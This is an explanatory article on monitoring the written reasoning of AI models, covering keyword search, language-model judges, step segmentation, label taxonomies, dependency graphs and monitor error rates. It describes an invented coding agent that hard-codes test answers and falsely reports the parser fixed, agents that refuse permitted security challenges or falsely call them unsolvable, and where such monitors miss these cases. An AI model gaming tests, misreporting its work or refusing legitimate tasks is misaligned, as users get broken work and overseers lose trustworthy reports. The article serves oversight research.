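# Semantic monitoring of AI reasoning steps

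## What a text log of reasoning leaves out

Semantic monitoring of AI reasoning is a group of methods for recording what the steps of a model's written reasoning mean. Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer a question or take an action, and most systems store it as plain text. Plain text is easy to store and search, but a search matches wording, while the people who supervise these models usually want to know what the model claimed or planned and whether the written plan affected what it then did.

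### Tokens, traces and monitors

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, describes how the model turns the text so far (its context) into a raw score for each possible next token. The scores are converted to probabilities, and the system usually draws the next token at random according to them. That token is added to the context, and the cycle repeats. To produce the scores, the model computes a long vector of numbers for each token at each layer. A text log normally contains none of these vectors, which are called activations or hidden states.

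The chain of thought is the text a model generates as working before its answer or action. Older models produced one when a prompt asked them to reason aloud. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish these from reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. During the reinforcement-learning phase of that training, developers generally reward the final result and do not directly grade the working. The written tokens also serve as working memory, because the model uses them as context for what it writes next. However, the chain of thought is not a full record of the computation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes it in the brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) as often meaningfully correlated with a model's high-level reasoning, but not guaranteed to reflect the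 internal computation perfectly.

An agent is a model that works on a task over many turns by calling tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as repeatedly gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome, while surrounding software (the harness) runs the tools and manages the turns. A reasoning trace is the stored chain of thought from one run, and for an agent it also includes the tool calls and their results. A step is a part of a trace, such as a sentence or a paragraph, that an analyst treats as one unit.

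A monitor is a person, a small classifier or another language model that reads a trace, or data about it, and decides whether something needs flagging. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), and Korbak and colleagues argue for using such monitors on the chain of thought. One reason to automate the work is the volume of text. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, looked for cheating in its own evaluations, it judged it infeasible to read every transcript by hand and used language models as reviewers.

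### What a search can find

A text log keeps a trace as strings of characters. The simplest thing to do with it is a keyword search, and the next simplest is a regular expression, a pattern that matches a family of similar strings. The documentation of the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, UK AISI's *Scanners*, gives a typical case: a scanner that searches a model's messages for "password", "secret" and "token" in case they point to leaked credentials. An analyst can run such a scanner while an evaluation is in progress or over a directory of old logs months later. (The third keyword also happens to be the ordinary name for the pieces of text described above, so an agent at work on language-model software would set the scanner off all day.)

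Searches of this kind work well for text that software always words the same way. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends them for standard error messages such as "command not found".

A reader can also replay a log by going through the recorded messages, tool calls and results in their original order. Running the agent again from the same starting point may produce a different course of events, because the system samples its tokens and a small early difference can change which tool the agent calls and what it sees afterwards. Replay therefore shows what happened in one run, but not what would have happened if one step had read differently.

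Free text is much harder to search than error messages, because the same idea can be phrased in many ways. Dubois and colleagues ran agents on 40 computer-security challenges, ten times each, and got lower scores than they expected. They read some of the transcripts and found agents that declined key steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway. They then searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but a manual check showed that it missed clear refusals containing none of these terms, and that models of different generations refused in different words. Some agents never explicitly refused, but gave up and claimed that the challenge was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken.

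The reverse problem is that one phrase has many uses. Researchers often use keywords to find self-reflection, the moments when a model goes back over its own work. *ReflCtrl* (2025) splits each trace at blank lines, marks a piece as reflection if it contains a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check", and validates this rule with a language-model judge. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) uses a longer list, reports that "wait" made up about 97.2% of all hits in outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and on that basis calls the word a reliable indicator. But that figure doesn't show how many of the hits were reflection, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that "wait" and "try again" frequently produce false alarms.

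That study used a short list of stricter terms, including "recheck", "reconsider" and "check again", but the list still produced false positives. In one response, the model was looking for a multiple of 23 by trial and wrote that if a value of *k* failed, it should "increase *k* and check again". Here the phrase meant testing the next value, not reviewing earlier work. The vocabulary also varied by model family: "re-evaluate" and "verify again" were common in Qwen models and absent from DeepSeek's, while Llama models favoured "think again". A keyword list tuned on one family could therefore undercount the same behaviour in another. Using a language model (GPT-4o-mini) as the detector caught reflection that contained no keyword, but it also made mistakes. It labelled as reflection a response that tried 496, found that 3 does not divide it, and moved on to 492. The researchers ended up requiring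 both methods to agree.

The vocabulary of a reasoning trace can help predict behaviour that a careful reader misses. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* introduces nine tasks in which an analyst must infer something about a model from its traces. Language-model monitors and human reviewers both frequently did no better than chance on these tasks. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, which presents the same work, reports that a statistical analysis of word frequencies often beat the language-model monitors on data unlike the data used to develop the methods. However, a classifier of this kind needs labelled examples, and it makes a prediction about the whole trace without explaining what any step means.

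### Content, function and effect

"The meaning of a step" can refer to the step's content, function or effect. The content is what the step asserts, which may be a claim about the world, a calculation or a statement of intent. The function is the step's role in the reasoning, such as planning, checking or concluding. The effect is how the outcome would change if the step changed.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A user asks a coding agent to repair a date parser, a function that converts written dates to a standard form. The repository contains one test, and the trace has four steps.

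| Step in the trace | Content | Function | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The test calls the parser on three dates only." | A true claim about the test file | Gathering information | Had the test drawn dates at random, the agent would have had to write a general parser |
| "I'll return the expected value for each of those." | A statement of intent | Planning | With a different plan here, the agent usually repairs the parser |
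| The agent edits the file so that three inputs give three stored answers. | Three pairs of dates, written as code | Acting | The test passes; the parser still fails on other dates |
| "The date parser is fixed and the test passes." | Two claims, the first false and the second true | Reporting | No change to the code, but the user may rely on a broken parser |

A search of this trace for "cheat" or "hack" finds nothing. Adding "expected value" to the search terms would catch it, but would also flag many honest repairs, since any agent that reads a failing test will mention the value the test expected. The original terms would also wrongly flag an agent that wrote "returning fixed answers would be cheating, so I'll parse the string properly". The trace is invented, but OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that monitoring chains of thought exposed models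 subverting tests in coding tasks.

A monitor could not find the problem from any single column of the table. The content of the first step is harmless and true, and a careful programmer might write the same sentence. The functions of the steps also follow a sensible order, in which the agent gathers information, plans, acts and reports. The problem is that the plan doesn't match what the user asked for and the claim at the end is false. A monitor can only recognise the false claim by comparing it with the edited file.

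The effect column is different in kind, because nobody can read it off the text. In the example it is simply stipulated. To establish it for a real trace, an experimenter would have to change a step, let the agent continue, and compare the results. Korbak and colleagues suggest a test of this sort for whole chains of thought: alter the text and check whether the final output changes. For a single step *s* and an outcome *O*, one way to write the effect is

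effect of *s* on *O* = P(*O* | earlier steps, *s*) − P(*O* | earlier steps, *s*′)

where *s*′ is a replacement for the step and P(*O* | …) is the probability of the outcome when the agent continues from there. Because each continuation is a random draw, one rerun on each side settles little. Suppose the experimenter runs 100 continuations from the second step as written and 100 from a replacement that proposes a general parser, and that the agent stores the three answers in 90 of the first group and 15 of the second. The estimated effect is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. The result depends on the replacement. Substituting a paraphrase tests whether the exact wording matters, while substituting a contrary plan tests whether the decision does.

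A monitor can mistake the mention of a consideration in a reasoning trace for a sign that the answer depended on it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, took 10,276 traces from 12 models in which a planted hint had moved the model to a particular wrong answer, and checked whether each trace acknowledged the hint. In a typical trace, the model mentions that a professor suggested B, works through the problem and reports arriving at B as well. A set of 38 regular expressions counts this as an acknowledgement because the hint appears in the text. A language-model judge, told to look for the hint as a reason for the answer, does not. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion in this way, the regular expressions found an acknowledgement in 96.8% of traces and the judge in 53.9%. The regular expressions detect only mentions, while the judge comes closer to detecting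 dependence. But the judge also sees only the text, and Young notes that none of his classifiers can tell whether the model's internal computation relied on the hint.

A reasoning step's function can also be a poor guide to its effect. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared answers to the same questions with and without self-reflection, drawing 100 responses per question from the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In nearly half the cases, the responses with self-reflection were no more accurate. The comparison sorted finished responses without altering any steps, so it is weak evidence about cause. It is still a good reason not to assume that a step labeled "checking" helped.

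Methods of semantic monitoring differ, with some overlap, in whether they target a reasoning step's function, content or effect. Labelling schemes, which assign each step a category from a fixed list, target function. Language models that read a trace mainly target content, though a prompt can ask them about function too. Embeddings, which are vectors that place texts with similar meanings close together, also mainly target content. So do methods that translate hidden states into words, but that content may never have been written in the trace. Dependency graphs map how one step rests on another. They target effect when their builders test the links by intervention, but only apparent logical structure when their builders infer the links from the text. Probes, small classifiers trained on activations, predict what a model will do, which is evidence about the outcome but not that any particular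 step produced it. Monitoring of agents, including what some engineers call cognitive observability, combines several of these methods and adds the record of actions.

### Counting a monitor's errors

Comparing these methods requires a common way to count mistakes. In another invented example, a monitor reads 1,000 traces from coding agents, and careful human review has established that 50 of the agents stored the test's answers instead of repairing the code.

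| | Monitor flags the trace | Monitor does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stored the answers (50) | 40 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Agent did honest work (950) | 30 false positives | 920 true negatives |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of real cases that the monitor flags: 40/50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake: 30/950, or about 3.2%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 40/70, or about 57%. F1 combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean,

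F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which here comes to about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low, so a monitor cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only its one surest case.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 96% in this example, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score 95%. Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is. If only 10 of the 1,000 agents had stored the answers, the same recall and false positive rate would give 8 correct flags and about 31 wrong ones, and precision would drop to roughly 20%.

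A single figure, such as recall or accuracy, can be a misleading measure of a monitor. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested language-model judges on chains of reasoning with faulty steps inserted. DeepSeek-V3.1 detected 94.7% of the faulty steps, the best recall of the three judges, but it also flagged 29.6% of the correct ones. o4-mini detected 92.0% and flagged 10.4%, which makes it more useful for most purposes. When the judges read whole chains instead of single steps, they reported errors in 40.4% to 54.9% of the chains that had none. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), two judges looked for traces containing a statement that a hint influenced the answer. Their accuracy was similar, at 87% and 80%, but their precision was 80% and 36%, so nearly two thirds of the second judge's flags were wrong.

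All of these measures, including accuracy, also depend on the labels treated as correct. After their keyword search failed, Dubois and colleagues built a refusal scanner on a language model (they name both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in describing its validation) and checked it on 400 samples that a researcher had labelled. It reached an F1 of 0.998 in detecting whether an agent had refused. While reviewing those results, they found the agents that had abandoned the challenge and called it unsolvable, and they rewrote the definition of an indirect refusal to include them.

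## Splitting a trace into steps and labelling what each step does

Before labelling what a step does, researchers have to decide where it starts and ends. They have no agreed method for splitting a trace into steps, and the method they choose changes which labels the steps get.

### Where one step ends

The simplest unit is the sentence. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, split their traces into sentences because a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, object that one step in hard mathematics often takes several sentences. They split at blank lines instead, which they believe is the most common practice. Reasoning models tend to leave a blank line between thoughts without being prompted to, so a program can find the boundaries from the text alone, while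 the model is still writing.

Another approach is to prompt the model to write a special marker whenever it starts a new step, then split the trace at the markers. This adds tokens, and models make mistakes because they weren't trained to do this. A related method splits the trace where the model is uncertain about its next token. Belkhiter and colleagues note that this method often splits between equations, and that it needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

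Finally, an analyst can have a second language model divide the trace into steps. This model can split the text by meaning instead of punctuation, but it takes more compute and may divide the same trace differently on another run.

The invented trace of the coding agent shows how much the splitting method can matter. Suppose the agent wrote its first two sentences (the test uses three dates; return the expected value for each) as one paragraph, edited the file, and then wrote its closing sentence separately. Suppose also that it was told to mark its steps but wrote only one marker, after the edit.

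| Way of splitting | Steps | Labels, one per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences, with the edit as its own step | 4 | Gathering information, planning, acting, reporting |
| Blank lines | 3 | Planning, acting, reporting |
| Markers written by the agent | 2 | Acting, reporting |
| A language model asked for one claim or action per step | 5 | Gathering information, planning, acting, reporting, reporting |

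If the trace is split at blank lines, the opening paragraph becomes one step that both gathers information and states a plan. A labeller limited to one label per step has to drop one of these, and the observation about the three dates is lost. If the trace is split at the agent's own marker, the plan is lost too, because it shares a step with the edit. The language model's split is the most useful here because it separates the true and false claims in the closing sentence. Reporting makes up 25%, 33%, 50% or 40% of the steps, depending on the row, although the agent's text is the same in every row. Any statistic that counts steps depends on how the trace was split, so percentages from studies that split traces differently aren't directly comparable.

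Sentences and paragraphs may differ less than this in real mathematics traces. Bogdan and colleagues studied traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, which averaged 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences, or about 29 tokens per sentence. Belkhiter and colleagues split the same model's work on similar problems at blank lines, and their steps averaged about 34 tokens, so many of the model's paragraphs are probably a single sentence or equation. The difference would be larger for an agent that writes dense paragraphs between tool calls.

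### Two fixed label sets

Once the steps exist, someone needs a list of labels. Bogdan and colleagues adapted theirs from earlier work on reasoning models and ended up with eight categories, which they used to compare how strongly different kinds of sentence influence the answer. Kanishk Gandhi and co-authors (2025) used a shorter list of four behaviours to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, give these definitions of the four:

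- Verification: the model checks its steps against rules or data.
- Backtracking: the model returns to an earlier point to correct a mistake or try another path.
- Subgoal setting: the model breaks the problem into smaller parts.
- Backward chaining: the model starts from the desired result and works out what would have to be true to reach it.

The table sets the eight categories against the behaviours that come closest by definition.

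| Category in *Thought Anchors* | What the sentence does | Closest of the four behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Reads or rephrases the problem | None |
| Plan generation | States or chooses a plan | Subgoal setting or backward chaining, for some plans |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact, formula or detail | None |
| Active computation | Calculates or manipulates symbols | None |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses confusion, re-evaluates or backtracks | Backtracking, sometimes verification |
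| Result consolidation | Combines or summarises intermediate results | None |
| Self checking | Re-checks earlier steps | Verification |
| Final answer emission | States the final answer | None |

The four behaviours leave most of a trace unlabelled. In Bogdan and colleagues' data, active computation accounts for 32.7% of sentences and fact retrieval for 20.1%, and neither has a counterpart among the four. Plan generation makes up 15.5% and uncertainty management 14.0%. Problem setup (2.4%) and final answers (0.7%) are rare. These gaps are reasonable if the aim is to find a few habits that help a model learn, but not if a monitor has to record the whole trace.

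The two sets can also disagree about a sentence that both cover. In one trace from *Thought Anchors*, the problem is to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. Late in the trace the model writes, "Wait, but just to be thorough, let me check the hundreds place". Bogdan and colleagues' labeller called this uncertainty management. By Gandhi and co-authors' definitions it is verification, because the model is going back to check a count and has not abandoned anything. The same disagreement arises over an earlier sentence, in which the model says it needs to check whether a range of pages is fully included. The labeller also chose uncertainty management for "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", but none of Gandhi and co-authors' four behaviours clearly fits, since the model has neither checked anything nor changed course.

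Some of this comes from forcing one label onto a sentence that does two things. The prompt Bogdan and colleagues gave their labeller, GPT-4o, allowed several labels per sentence and included "unknown" for sentences that fitted no other category, but their analysis places each sentence in a single category. Keeping all the labels would often be safer for a monitor, because a sentence can express doubt and introduce a check at the same time.

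Both label sets also come from work on problem-solving, so some of an agent's steps are hard to label. The coding agent's edit to the file doesn't clearly fit any of the eight categories, except perhaps active computation, and "The date parser is fixed" could be result consolidation or a final answer. A label set for agents would also need categories for actions such as asking for permission, reading a file or waiting for a program to finish.

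### How TRACES builds and uses its labels

Belkhiter and colleagues wanted to use labels to save time and money. Reasoning models often keep working long after they have found the right answer. If a program could detect when a model switches from building an answer to checking it, the program could stop the model early.

Two open models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, produced 100 traces on competition mathematics problems, totalling 6,897 steps. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the traces cut into numbered steps and asked it to identify the different types of step without a preset list and suggest a label for each. It produced 162 distinct labels for the first model's steps and 179 for the second's. The researchers then merged by hand the labels that seemed to mean the same thing.

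The ReasonType taxonomy has 13 categories of reasoning step: problem restatement, context repetition, definition recall, formula substitution, symbolic transformation, edge case, pattern recognition, exploration, interpretation, self-talk, verification, heuristic or intuition, and final conclusion. An additional label, "other", covers steps that fit none of these.

Merging the labels required judgement. Combining "value substitution" and "application of formula" into formula substitution is hard to dispute. But "confirmation" became verification when it came from one model's traces and self-talk when it came from the other's. "Plan of action" also became self-talk, whereas Bogdan and colleagues give planning its own category. A monitor using ReasonType to look for plans would therefore have to search a category that also contains minor remarks.

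To find out which labels signal that a model already has its answer, the researchers interrupted it after every step and made it answer immediately. They recorded the first step at which this forced answer was correct. In traces that ended correctly, that step came within the first third of the steps on average. Problem restatement and definition recall were common before it and rarer afterwards, while verification and final conclusion became more common afterwards. The researchers called restatement and recall constructive, called verification and conclusion evaluative, and ignored the other nine categories from then on.

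Their stopping signal is the share of constructive steps among all the constructive and evaluative steps so far:

R = constructive steps / (constructive steps + evaluative steps).

GPT-4o-mini takes nearly a second to label a step, which is too slow when a trace has hundreds of steps. The researchers had it label a large set of traces, then used those labels to train BERT, a much smaller model with about 110 million parameters that takes one or two hundredths of a second per step. Training a small model on a larger one's output is called distillation. The small model only decides whether a step is constructive, evaluative or neither, because some of the 13 categories are too rare to provide many training examples.

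The system then works as follows:

1. The reasoning model writes until it produces a blank line.
2. The tagger reads the finished step and puts it in one of the three classes.
3. The program recalculates R and compares it with a threshold.
4. If R has been below the threshold for five steps in a row, the program stops the model.
5. The program asks the model for its best answer so far and allows it 100 more tokens to give one.

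Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the model has written six constructive steps. After four evaluative steps, R is exactly 0.6, and after a fifth it falls to 6/11, or about 0.55. The program stops the model four steps later, unless enough new constructive steps bring R back up. Because R covers the whole trace, a long run of constructive steps at the start delays the stop. After 20 constructive steps, the model would need 14 evaluative steps to bring R below 0.6.

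### What the TRACES results show

The tagger agreed well with GPT-4o-mini, whose labels it was trained on. Belkhiter and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. It was 0.82 to 0.83 on held-out data of the kind used in training, and 0.76 to 0.88 on other models and datasets. In a later test on three newer models, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. The lowest value came from graduate-level science questions, where one model's evaluative steps had an F1 of only 0.50. All these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, so they would be just as high if the tagger had learned to repeat GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

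The abstract reports a 20–50% reduction in tokens with accuracy comparable to normal generation, but the detailed results are more mixed. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at two thresholds. The first two rows are averages over five runs, and the others come from one run each.

| Benchmark | Normal accuracy | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.0% | 90.9%, saving 9.9% of tokens | 90.6%, saving 14.2% |
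| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 92.3% | 89.2%, saving 15.1% | 81.1%, saving 35.6% |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 48.3% | 41.7%, saving 19.6% | 30.0%, saving 39.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 60.3% | 58.9%, saving 19.1% | 60.3%, saving 34.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple subjects) | 65.2% | 66.9%, saving 23.1% | 66.5%, saving 29.4% |

The claim holds up on the science and general-knowledge questions. On MATH500, accuracy falls by 11 percentage points when about a third of the tokens are saved, and by 19 when half are saved. The researchers acknowledge that harder problems need a lower threshold, and their step counts may explain why. Among the MATH500 problems it solved, the model wrote an average of 0.25 evaluative steps before first reaching the right answer on the easiest problems and 4.38 on the hardest. Checking is sometimes part of finding the answer, so a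 rule that treats it as a sign that the model has finished will sometimes stop too soon.

Simple alternatives also did well without labelling anything. When the researchers just asked the same model to be brief, it used 20.6% fewer tokens on MATH500 and scored 93.3%. At a similar saving, 21.6%, TRACES scored 86.5%. The comparison came out slightly the other way for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, where TRACES scored 79.2% and the request for brevity 77.1%, with savings of 43% and 45%. A fixed token limit roughly matched TRACES as well, and where it did better it was by at most 2 to 4 points. (The limit has to be set with the model's usual output length in mind, and TRACES doesn't need that.)

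The fine distinctions in ReasonType contributed little to the result, since the trade-off between accuracy and token use stayed much the same when its 13 categories were merged into six, four, three or even two. The experiment therefore supports a rough distinction between building an answer and checking it, but it is weak evidence that the other categories mark real differences in what the model is doing.

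A side result may be more useful for monitoring than the token savings. The researchers counted loops, in which a model goes from evaluative steps back to constructive ones and then evaluates again. Correct traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had 4.7 loops on average and incorrect ones 13.8, and the two other models tested showed the same pattern. A text search would probably miss these loops because they are defined by the order of the steps' functions. However, the counts are not adjusted for trace length. Models tend to write more on problems they find hard, and longer traces have more room for loops, so some of the difference may only reflect difficulty.

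### Labels drawn from comparing models

ReasonType came from a model's free-form descriptions of individual steps. Chen and colleagues' method, LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy (LOT), instead derives labels from differences between models' reasoning. They argue that a list fixed in advance can bias an analysis towards the researchers' theories and hide unexpected behaviour.

LOT starts with two traces from different models answering the same question. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, describes features that distinguish them. LOT identifies each trace's source only by a code name, such as "Omelet", so that Llama can't rely on prior information about a well-known model. Llama then marks where each feature occurs in other traces.

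One way to record the features is to note only whether each one is present in a trace. Another is to label the trace sentence by sentence and count how often each feature appears. Both turn a trace into a row of numbers, which a logistic regression (a simple classifier that gives each feature a weight) uses to learn to predict which model wrote the trace. When the classifier gets a new pair wrong, Llama reads that pair and proposes further features. The process ends after 20 rounds without a change to the feature list, or when it has gone through a set maximum number of examples.

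Chen and colleagues applied this to 24,444 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and coding questions. Each test involved two models, so guessing would be right half the time. They report 80–100% accuracy for models that differ substantially in size, family or specialism. Accuracy was 80–93% for the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and fell for pairs closer in size. In the hardest case they tabulate, LOT distinguished AceReason-Nemotron-14B from the model it was fine-tuned from with 65% accuracy on MATH-500.

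The researchers also had the same annotator label traces with the four behaviours from Gandhi et al., then trained the same kind of classifier on those labels. In the comparisons between Qwen3 sizes, LOT was more accurate by 11.7% on average. They also compared AceReason with five other models on five benchmarks. The averages over those 25 comparisons are as follows.

| Label set | Presence only | Counts |
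|---|---|---|
| Four fixed behaviours | 60% | 77% |
| LOT | 72% | 85% |

Counting how often each behaviour occurs matters more than the choice of label set. The four fixed behaviours with counts do better than LOT without them. Most of these models check their work and set subgoals at some point, but they differ in how often they do so. A monitor that records only whether a trace contains verification loses this information.

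LOT's lead over the fixed set is unsurprising, because LOT chooses features that separate the two models being compared. In one set of repeated runs, it collected about 18 of them, against four on the fixed list. The result shows that LOT's labels are better for telling models apart, but not that they describe reasoning better. If two models shared a dangerous habit, LOT might not label it, because the label wouldn't help separate them. Chen and colleagues also note that LOT may miss some differences between two models because it can stop once it has found enough to separate them.

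LOT also gives Llama examples of reasoning behaviours (verification, backtracking, backward chaining and subgoal setting), but instructs it not to limit itself to them.

It did find behaviours that are on neither fixed list. Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, whose reasoning training used only coding data, wrote Python functions to solve 20% of the MATH-500 problems, even when the question contained no code. Qwen3-8B used code-based reasoning in 2%, and only to interpret diagrams that the question gave as code. Some Qwen3 models "visualised" molecules by writing out their structural formulas.

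The lists were fairly stable. The researchers repeated one comparison with five random seeds and got 93 features in total. These fell into 17 groups by similarity of meaning, and most groups included features from at least four of the five runs.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the features were related to correct answers. They had smaller Qwen3 models summarise their own traces, add or remove steps according to which features were associated with correct answers, and expand the summaries back into full reasoning. Accuracy on GPQA rose by 3.3–5.7% for three of the four models. The fourth, with 1.7 billion parameters, did worse than with its original traces, apparently because summarising had already damaged them. The edits changed several features at once, as well as the content of the reasoning, so the gain cannot be credited to any one label.

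### How far annotators agree

All the labels so far come from language models. Whether they can be trusted depends partly on whether another annotator would have chosen the same ones. The usual measure is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two annotators would agree on 20% of steps by chance, a kappa of 0.6 means they agree on 68%.

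Belkhiter and colleagues had four models label the same 1,000 steps with ReasonType, five times each. The diagonal of the table shows how well each model agreed with itself across the five runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two sets of labels. The other cells show how well two models' most frequent labels for each step matched, measured by Cohen's kappa, which compares two sets.

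| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.780 | 0.601 | 0.457 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4o | | 0.799 | 0.445 | 0.384 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | | | 0.722 | 0.398 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | | | | 0.587 |

Belkhiter and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini is a reliable annotator. The diagonal shows that it is consistent, but a model can make the same mistake five times. The highest agreement between different models, 0.601, is between two from the same company, so it may partly reflect shared biases. The researchers attribute the lower scores of Llama and Mixtral to their being weaker models. That may be right for Mixtral, whose labels often varied between runs. But Llama was nearly as consistent as GPT-4o-mini, and their agreement was still only 0.457, which seems to reflect a different interpretation of the categories more than a weaker model.

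A further test compared classifiers trained on the real labels with classifiers trained on the same labels in random order. Those trained on the real labels learned to recognise verification, exploration and self-talk in new text, while the others almost never found them. Belkhiter and colleagues take this as support for the labels. The result shows that the labels follow some pattern in the text, but a labeller that marked every step containing "check" as verification would also pass the test easily. Bogdan and colleagues found that a simple classifier could recover their eight categories from the reasoning model's activations with a macro-F1 of 0.71. This similarly shows that the categories correspond to something inside the model, though not necessarily to what a careful human reader would choose.

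Belkhiter and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not have people label any steps. We therefore don't know how often two people would agree on a ReasonType label, or how often either would agree with GPT-4o-mini. Bogdan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also each relied on one language model for their labels. Dubois and colleagues checked a refusal scanner against 400 hand-labelled samples, which suggests that such a check is practical, although deciding whether an agent refused is much easier than choosing among 13 functions. If people agreed with each other only at 0.6, no tagger could be expected to do much better, and it would make sense to use fewer categories or define them more clearly.

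### What "verification" leaves open

Even if every annotator agreed on a label, it would describe only what the step appears to do. In Bogdan and colleagues' example of self checking, the model says it will verify the area of a circle, substitutes the radius into the formula again, gets 25π again and writes "Correct". This would catch an arithmetic mistake but not a wrong formula, because the check uses the same formula.

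A check can also be for something other than whether the answer is correct. Chen and colleagues noticed that Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, used many steps on a coding benchmark to confirm that its answer was in the required format. A tagger could reasonably label these steps verification, and counting them would make the model look careful about the problem.

The trace about the 488-page book shows that steps labelled as self checking can miss an error. When counting the 4s, the model found 48 in the units place, where there are 49, so it got a difference of 89 instead of 90. It then wrote that the difference seemed large and added, "Let me go through each step again". Bogdan and colleagues' labeller marked that sentence and at least three later ones, one of which began with "Correct", as self checking. The model still got the answer wrong, and a monitor would have had to count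 the 4s itself to discover that from the trace.

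## Mapping how steps depend on one another

A label describes a step on its own, but many steps only make sense in relation to others. Suppose the coding agent writes "so that works". "That" could refer to its plan to return three stored answers, or to a general parser it has just tried on new dates. A labeller would probably mark the sentence as verification in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a monitor has to know which earlier step "that" refers to.

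In a dependency graph, each step is a node, and an edge runs from an earlier step to a later one that depends on it. Edges inferred from the text often differ from edges found by intervention.

### Turning a trace into a graph

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) takes the links from the text. Its nodes are usually sentences, but it splits a sentence if the clauses do different jobs. In "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check", the first half is reasoning and the second half is a plan. Each node has one of eight types: planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection or conclusion. Text that the model received, such as the problem or a tool's output, counts as context.

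The 14 edge types fall into four groups.

| Group | Edge types | What the edges record |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify | How a step came from earlier premises, plans or facts |
| Planning | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack | What prompted a plan, such as a result to check or a plan that failed |
| Reflection | positive, negative, uncertain | The model's stated opinion of an earlier step |
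| Validation | support, attack | Whether a later step agrees with an earlier one or contradicts it |

For each step, the annotator looks for the smallest set of earlier steps that would let a reader judge whether that step is correct. Edges always run from earlier steps to later ones, so the graph has no loops.

The coding agent's trace would form a simple chain. The observation about the three dates would lead to the plan (proceed), the plan to the edit (execute), and the edit to the claim that the parser is fixed (infer). A monitor could see that the claim depends on an edit covering three dates, and that no verify edge leads to a test on a fourth date. This example is an extrapolation, because the traces in the study came from mathematics, science and debating questions.

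Four of the researchers annotated 31 traces by hand, with two people working independently on each. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.885 for node types and 0.919 for edges. That is much better evidence than exists for the ReasonType labels. However, the annotators were members of the research team, and because they all started from the same division into steps, the figures don't include any disagreement about where a step ends.

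The researchers then used two of Google's Gemini models to annotate 1,260 traces containing about 247,700 steps. One model divides each trace into nodes and labels them, and the other picks, for each node, the earlier nodes that lead to it. Compared with the human annotations, the best models reached an F1 of 0.865 on node types but only 0.646 on edges. If missed edges and invented ones are about equally common, roughly a third of the edges are wrong. Agreement on edges was higher, at 0.869, when a person corrected 30 of the automatic graphs, but a reviewer may accept a plausible edge they wouldn't have drawn themselves. The annotation cost about $2,600, or $2 per trace.

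### Checks, abandoned plans and unused errors

The graphs separate checks that a model makes along the way from checks of a finished answer. Lee and colleagues counted 19.1 checks of the first kind and 6.1 of the second per trace. This may help explain why TRACES lost accuracy on hard problems.

Where a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the original was right in 64% of cases and the correction in 84%. The corrections helped overall, but models also contradicted many correct steps. Models' comments on their own steps were also somewhat informative. Steps that drew a positive comment were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for an uncertain comment and 45.6% for a negative one.

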